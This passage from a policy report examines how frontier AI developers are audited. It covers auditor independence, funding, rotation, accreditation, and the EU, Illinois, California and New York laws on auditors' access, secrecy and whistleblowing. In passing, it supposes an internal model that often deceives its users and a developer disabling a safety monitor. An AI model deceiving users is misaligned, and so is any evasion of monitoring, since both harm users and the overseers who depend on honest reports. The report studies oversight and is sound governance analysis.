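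Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to an unauthorised employee. This weakens protection for employees who want to talk, because OpenAI may learn who they are before Apollo learns what concerns them. OpenAI could let employees go to its Safety and Security Committee instead. The committee could check that the information was within the audit's scope and approve the conversation without telling the employee's managers.

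A dishonest employee could still use the channel to the auditor as cover for stealing files. The developer needs a way to investigate, but an investigator who can read every message would also discourage honest employees from using the channel. Someone outside management could keep a sealed record of what employees send and open it only in response to a specific written allegation. In a dispute like OpenAI's, that person could check whether the employee had sent forbidden material, and the employee would at least know what the accusation was.

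### Who may join the audit team?

Vetting like OpenAI's can keep out both someone who would later work for a rival and a persistent critic. If it removes a critic, the rest of the team will know why.

A developer's objections to an auditor's proposed team members would be easier to check if the developer could object only on listed grounds, such as a security risk or a conflict of interest, and had to give the auditor its reasons. The auditor could then publish how many people it proposed and how many the developer rejected, without naming anyone. Readers would learn more from "OpenAI rejected four of our ten nominees" than from a statement that OpenAI had approved the team.

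*Cooling-off periods* make people wait before they move between a developer and its auditor. A former employee who waits two years before auditing the company has less loyalty to old colleagues and probably holds fewer of its shares. If an auditor waits a year before joining a rival developer, the secrets they know are less valuable, because many training methods and launch plans will be out of date.

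Rules that bar people from auditing their former employers shrink the pool of qualified auditors, because many of the people who know how frontier models work learned it at the developers. Suppose the world has 20 people qualified for a certain kind of audit, and eight of them worked at one of five developers in the past four years. If a four-year rule bars them only from auditing their former employer, each audit loses between one and two people on average. If it also bars them from auditing their former employer's competitors, every audit loses all eight. The narrower rule would address divided loyalties towards a former employer, and the broader one would also stop people from judging a company they used to compete with.

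Rules that restrict evaluators from moving to a developer could also make auditing jobs less attractive. An evaluator who can't work for any developer for a year after leaving gives up a year of a high salary, unless the auditor compensates them. METR might be able to afford that, but smaller organisations probably couldn't.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a less drastic rule for their medical guidelines. A panel member with a tie to a relevant company, including a maker of a competing product, can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI auditor could let a former OpenAI engineer explain the company's systems while others wrote the conclusions. The engineer might still influence colleagues, but readers would know that nobody with a recent tie had made the final judgement.

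### Pooled funding

Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would choose and pay the auditors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, that comes to roughly $10 million to $50 million each, similar to the average audit fees of companies in the S&P 500.

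A voluntary fund could still depend on its largest member. If one company paid $50 million and four others paid $10 million each, the first would supply

50 ÷ 90 ≈ 56 per cent

of the money, and the fund's managers would think twice before annoying it. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave. The PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms, gets most of its money this way, from fees that US law imposes on public companies and brokers.

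Andersen's record at Enron and the research on auditors' incentives both support ending direct payment of auditors by the companies they audit. This evidence shows that direct payment causes harm, but it doesn't show that paying auditors from a common fund would prevent that harm. Accounting offers little direct evidence on whether a common fund would work, because public companies still generally hire and pay their own auditors.

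Koivula and Tlaie's most encouraging precedent comes from engineering. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. The entrepreneurs all wanted to avoid explosions, and inspectors could check a brewery's boiler without learning its beer recipes. AI developers also want to avoid disasters, but their auditors may need to see the information that developers most want to hide from each other. Funding auditors jointly doesn't solve that problem, because each developer still decides how much to show them.

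### Assigning auditors and rotating them

If a third party assigned auditors, developers couldn't reward lenient ones with more work or replace strict ones. But developers would have to show their secrets to people they hadn't chosen, so the third party would need to check auditors' security and hear developers' objections.

Koivula and Tlaie also want auditors to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in the United Kingdom must. Rotation gives a new team a reason to find what the old one missed, and limits how much an auditor can gain by keeping one client happy. In accounting, a new firm lacks its predecessor's knowledge of the business, but it can rely on standard rules and records to get started.

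AI auditors have no such standard records, and each rotation exposes a developer's secrets to more people. If a developer hosts six evaluators and changes organisations every two years, 30 outsiders will have seen its secrets after ten years, compared with about 16 if it keeps one organisation that replaces one evaluator a year. There may also be too few auditors to rotate. A compromise that exposes the secrets to fewer people would be to keep the organisation and regularly change its team leader.

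### Accreditation

An accreditation body decides who is competent to do an audit. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that its criteria could include a track record of attacking models to find their weaknesses, strong internal security and approved methods. Accreditation would make it harder for a developer to reject a qualified auditor on vague security grounds, or to hire an incompetent one and call the result independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published by its AI Office, reports on a workshop about qualifications and independence.

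The policy non-profit Fathom proposes that governments license what it calls *independent verification organisations*. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, auditors could come to depend on the big labs for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Anthropic and OpenAI supported two California bills based on this idea, and the governor signed both in September.

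A licence doesn't guarantee an auditor's independence. The accounting firm Andersen was licensed and had a long history, but it still protected a valuable client. Demanding licensing criteria can also favour large firms that can handle the paperwork, and these firms often sell consulting too. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A licence that required good computer security but let auditors consult for the developers they audit would be an example.

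### An overseer for the auditors

After Enron, the US Congress created the PCAOB to replace a system in which accounting firms largely policed themselves. An equivalent for AI could read an auditor's unredacted report and notes, check whether the evidence supported the conclusions, and look for findings that the auditor softened after the developer commented. It could also ask the developer why an auditor lost access soon after publishing a critical report.

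The PCAOB's 2013 inspections of KPMG are evidence for having an overseer inspect auditors, because they found deficient audits that investors couldn't have discovered by reading KPMG's opinions. But they also showed that more than a decade of oversight had not made the audits reliable. Secret inspection plans also leaked from the PCAOB to KPMG.

A leak from an overseer of AI auditors could be worse, because its files might combine every developer's secrets and the weaknesses every auditor had found. Its inspectors could reduce this danger by reading sensitive evidence at the developer's offices and taking away only their judgement of the auditor's work. But more people would still know the secrets. The inspectors would come from the same small pool of experts as the auditors and face the same temptation to take a job at a developer afterwards.

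## What does the law say about auditors' access and secrecy?

The PCAOB can inspect accounting firms because the US Congress gave it that power. AI auditors have mostly worked under private contracts, which set both what they may see and what they must keep secret. Legislators have begun to write rules, but as of December 2026 most of the American ones have not taken effect. The European Commission can already demand access to a model, while no American law yet requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

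### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, when a company offers them in the European Union. Its strictest rules for these models apply to those with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The training run in the earlier example took about 16 times that. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them for dangers and secure them against theft, but the Act doesn't require developers to hire an outside auditor.

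Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from the developer. If these aren't enough to determine whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask for access through an ordinary software interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. Article 92 doesn't mention interviews with staff, which were an important part of METR's work at Anthropic.

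These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. If a developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials, experts and anyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The annex that covers chemical weapons inspectors has similar rules but, unlike Article 78, includes a procedure for investigating breaches. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models apply to developers, so the punishment for an expert who leaked a secret would depend on the expert's contract and on other laws. Article 92 doesn't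 require the Commission to publish what its experts find.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives outside evaluators a larger role. Developers can choose to follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

Signatories to the code agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They can skip this if a model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. Evaluators must have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights of an unreleased model. This presumably includes embedded evaluators with that access.

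The code also protects the auditor's secrets by forbidding developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's tests without permission. This addresses the problem that arose with FrontierMath, though an evaluator can't easily check whether a developer has obeyed.

The code bars developers from delaying publication of independent evaluators' findings on a released model by more than 30 business days, unless disclosure would materially increase the risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason. This limit wouldn't help Transluce, for example, publish results on a model that OpenAI uses only internally. Developers also publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, but they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

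### Illinois: compulsory audits from 2028

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its audit requirement starts a year later.

The requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue, including that of affiliates, above $500 million. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire if Anthropic still owns shares in it.

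The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's main section, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models. The developer writes the framework, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak one.

Developers must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. The act doesn't specify who decides what is necessary. A developer can require the auditor to sign a confidentiality agreement and read the materials on its premises, and can restrict notes and copies. These terms resemble the clean-room rules described earlier. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to prepare such rules well in advance and to look for auditors early. Financial auditors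 may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may have no formal audit experience.

The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must also describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow. The grounds for redaction are much narrower than OpenAI's right to ask Transluce to remove "other non-public information". But the developer decides for itself whether a passage meets them, and the act doesn't give the auditor a right to object publicly.

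State officials can request the audit report, but the developer may redact their copy too. Another part of the act exempts officials' unredacted copies from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

Penalties under the act also fall on developers, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. The act sets no penalty for an auditor who leaks information. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but the theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer might therefore not have to report that a thief had taken its model's weights from an auditor.

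### California and New York

The two California acts that Anthropic and OpenAI supported regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) creates an official designation for independent verification organisations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, and the state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria.

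SB 813 gives designated auditors no right of access, so their access will still depend on contracts. It also doesn't expressly require them to keep what they learn secret. But the state's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must take "lapses in cybersecurity" into account, so an auditor could lose its official status over a leak. Each auditor must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding, and can redact secrets from that report. Auditors don't have to publish the results of individual audits.

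The second act, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may audit the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. This restriction would apply to a check of whether a developer complies with SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI, but perhaps not to a study like METR's of how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

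An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from disclosing a company's confidential information without its written permission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. It made exceptions for listed cases, such as a subpoena or an official inquiry by a regulator. The copy of the bill in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* still includes this clause, but the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not. Legislators also dropped a ban on taking a job with the audited company within 12 months of the audit. The final version only forbids people to seek or accept such a job while working on the audit.

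AB 1405 requires auditors to report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, but the report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it. Auditors must also keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. This lets someone recheck a disputed finding, but it also means the documents could be stolen during that time. If an auditor used one audit to satisfy both California and Illinois law, California could require it to keep documents that Illinois law allows the developer to stop it from taking away.

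New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Latham & Watkins explains, it resembles California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Both laws make large developers describe how they use outside assessors, but neither requires an audit. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

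Each company that signed the White House's AI accord promises to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether the company's controls and monitoring are "operating as intended" and report to a committee of its board. The clauses reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't specify which models or records the auditor may see, what it must keep secret, or whether anyone outside the company will read its findings. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. OpenAI could therefore present its narrow November agreements as meeting its commitments.

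The accord's signatories accept that turning these steps into law may make sense. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from June 2026, has a subtitle on independent verification and whistleblowers. A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. SB 315 lets developers follow a federal rule instead if the state has approved it and it requires audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois, so a voluntary promise wouldn't be enough.

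| | Who must have an audit | What the auditor may see | Secrecy | What must be published | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Nobody routinely, but the Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | The model and its source code | Article 78 | Nothing about the evaluation | In force |
| **EU code of practice** | Signatories, for systemic risks, with exceptions | Enough to test the model | Evaluators agree to protect commercial secrets | Summaries, where necessary | Voluntary, in use |
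| **Illinois SB 315** | Large frontier developers, every year | All reasonably necessary materials | Terms set by the developer | A summary and the redacted report | Audits start in 2028 |
| **California SB 813** | Nobody | Left to contract | No express duty | No audit results | Starts in January 2027 |
| **California AB 1405** | Nobody | Left to contract | No express duty | Auditors' details, but no audit results | Registration required from 2029 |
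| **New York RAISE Act** | Nobody | Left to contract | No express duty | Developers' frameworks and reports, with redactions | Starts in January 2027 |
| **White House Accord** | The signatories, voluntarily | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Signed, not binding |

### Trade secrets and confidentiality agreements

In the United States, an auditor's duty of secrecy comes mainly from its contract and from trade-secret law. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. EU law has a similar test.

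This gives developers a legal reason to insist on non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that owners who reveal a secret to people with no duty to protect it lose their property right in it. If a developer showed an auditor its training methods without an NDA, a rival that later obtained the methods could argue that they were no longer a trade secret. Clean rooms and access logs also help a developer prove in court that it took reasonable measures to keep its information secret.

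Trade-secret law gives little protection against people who infer a secret, because it allows them to discover it by their own research. If a rival works out a model's size from two figures in an auditor's published report, the developer probably has no claim against the rival.

An auditor who deliberately sells a trade secret can owe damages and, under US criminal law, face up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. But an auditor whose carelessness lets hackers in usually hasn't stolen or disclosed anything in the sense that trade-secret law requires, so the developer would probably have to sue for negligence or breach of contract.

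Confidentiality agreements can also cover information that isn't a trade secret. An email showing that managers skipped a safety test may be worthless to a rival, but an agreement covering all non-public information would still stop the auditor from publishing it. Narrow redaction categories, like those in METR's agreement with Anthropic, matter for this reason.

### When auditors and employees may speak anyway

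Some laws override a promise of secrecy. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects an individual who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who found that a developer had lied to a regulator could use this protection, but it wouldn't cover a disclosure to a journalist. The Act protects the evaluator only from trade-secret claims and doesn't mention breach of contract.

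A separate SEC rule forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. Suppose a developer claimed in its share prospectus that nothing was slowing its research, but an evaluator had seen records of a severe chip shortage. The evaluator could report this to the SEC even if their contract prohibited it.

These exceptions help less when something is dangerous but legal. For example, a developer may be acting legally if it keeps an internal model that often deceives its users. Illinois goes further for *covered employees*, whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law.

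The act doesn't specify whether covered employees must work for the developer. An evaluator employed by an auditor might therefore qualify, although the rules about notices in the developer's workplaces seem to be meant for the developer's own staff. Employees are protected when they report to state or federal authorities, their superiors, or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include auditors, so an engineer who told an auditor about a disabled monitor would need some other source of protection.

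California's AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees only when they report that the auditor has broken the act's rules. The EU's general whistleblower law has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it can cover people who work for a company's contractors.

### Trading on audit data

Auditors may also know facts that would move share prices. US insider-trading law applies to outside professionals as well as a company's own staff. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer learned that his firm's client planned to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. The Supreme Court held that trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source can be fraud, even if the trader owes no duty to the company whose shares they buy. An evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement generally owes the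 developer such a duty.

The information has to be *material*, which broadly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. An unreleased model's scores could qualify, and so could the conclusions of the auditor's report before publication. The ban also covers shares in private companies, so an evaluator couldn't safely buy the developer's shares from an employee shortly before it lists on a stock exchange.

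Insider trading law may even cover trades in other companies' shares. In 2024, a jury found Matthew Panuwat, an employee of the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading. He had learned that Medivation was about to be taken over and bought options in a similar company whose share price was likely to rise on the news. An evaluator who knew that a developer was about to order far more chips might face a similar case for buying shares in the chip maker.

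Auditors can reduce the risk of insider trading by banning staff from trading the securities of developers and their main partners, and by recording who learned what and when. Knowing a secret without trading on it or passing it on is not insider trading. Separately, if an auditor agrees to let a prospectus cite its report as expert opinion, investors may be able to sue the auditor for errors in that part of the prospectus.

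### Subpoenas, lawsuits and public-records requests

A confidentiality agreement can't stop a court from demanding an auditor's files. Regulators and the parties to a lawsuit can obtain a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. For example, California's lawyers could ask for evaluators' notes in the state's case against OpenAI. An auditor who receives a subpoena would normally warn the developer, which could ask a judge to cancel or narrow it. US courts can limit subpoenas that seek trade secrets, often by allowing only lawyers and experts to read the documents.

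None of the American acts above creates an *audit privilege*, a right to keep an audit's contents out of court. The Supreme Court refused to create one for accountants in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), when the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's working papers. The firm's supporters argued that companies would be less open with their auditors if the government could read the papers. The court replied that an independent auditor has a duty to the public, unlike a lawyer, who represents a client. AI auditors also claim to serve the public, so they would find it hard to argue that they should have a privilege accountants were refused.

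Legislators can create a privilege that protects confidential information from disclosure in lawsuits. The law that set up the PCAOB keeps documents prepared for its inspections out of civil lawsuits. In Illinois, courts can't make licensed accountants reveal what they learn in confidence, but SB 315 doesn't extend this protection to other auditors. A privilege would make developers more willing to share records, but it could stop the victims of an AI accident from learning that an auditor had warned the company.

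California's SB 813 could make demands for auditors' notes more common. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the bill makes it relevant, but not conclusive, that a developer was audited to a recognised standard. The developer would cite its audit as evidence of care, and the plaintiffs would then want to read the auditor's notes. An earlier version of the bill presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care.

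A court order can also override a promise to delete data. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT records that it would otherwise have deleted. An auditor that received a similar order would have to keep a developer's records, even if its contract required it to destroy them.

Freedom-of-information laws let members of the public request government records. They generally don't cover a private auditor such as METR, but they can cover documents it gives to a public body. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are both part of government, so people can request their records. US federal law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. British and EU law also protect commercial interests, but officials may have to release commercially sensitive information if the public interest in disclosure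 is strong enough.

The Illinois General Assembly wrote more specific exemptions, which cover unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes and working papers that reach the state's emergency management agency or attorney general. The exemptions don't mention subpoenas, so they wouldn't keep the same notes out of a lawsuit. The act also exempts reports that employees make "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. This looks like a drafting mistake, and someone who wanted an employee's report could try to exploit it.

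California's AB 1405 lets the state obtain information from an auditor when investigating misconduct, but doesn't itself exempt that information from disclosure under the state's public-records law. To withhold any developer's secrets it contained, the state would have to rely on that law's general exemptions.
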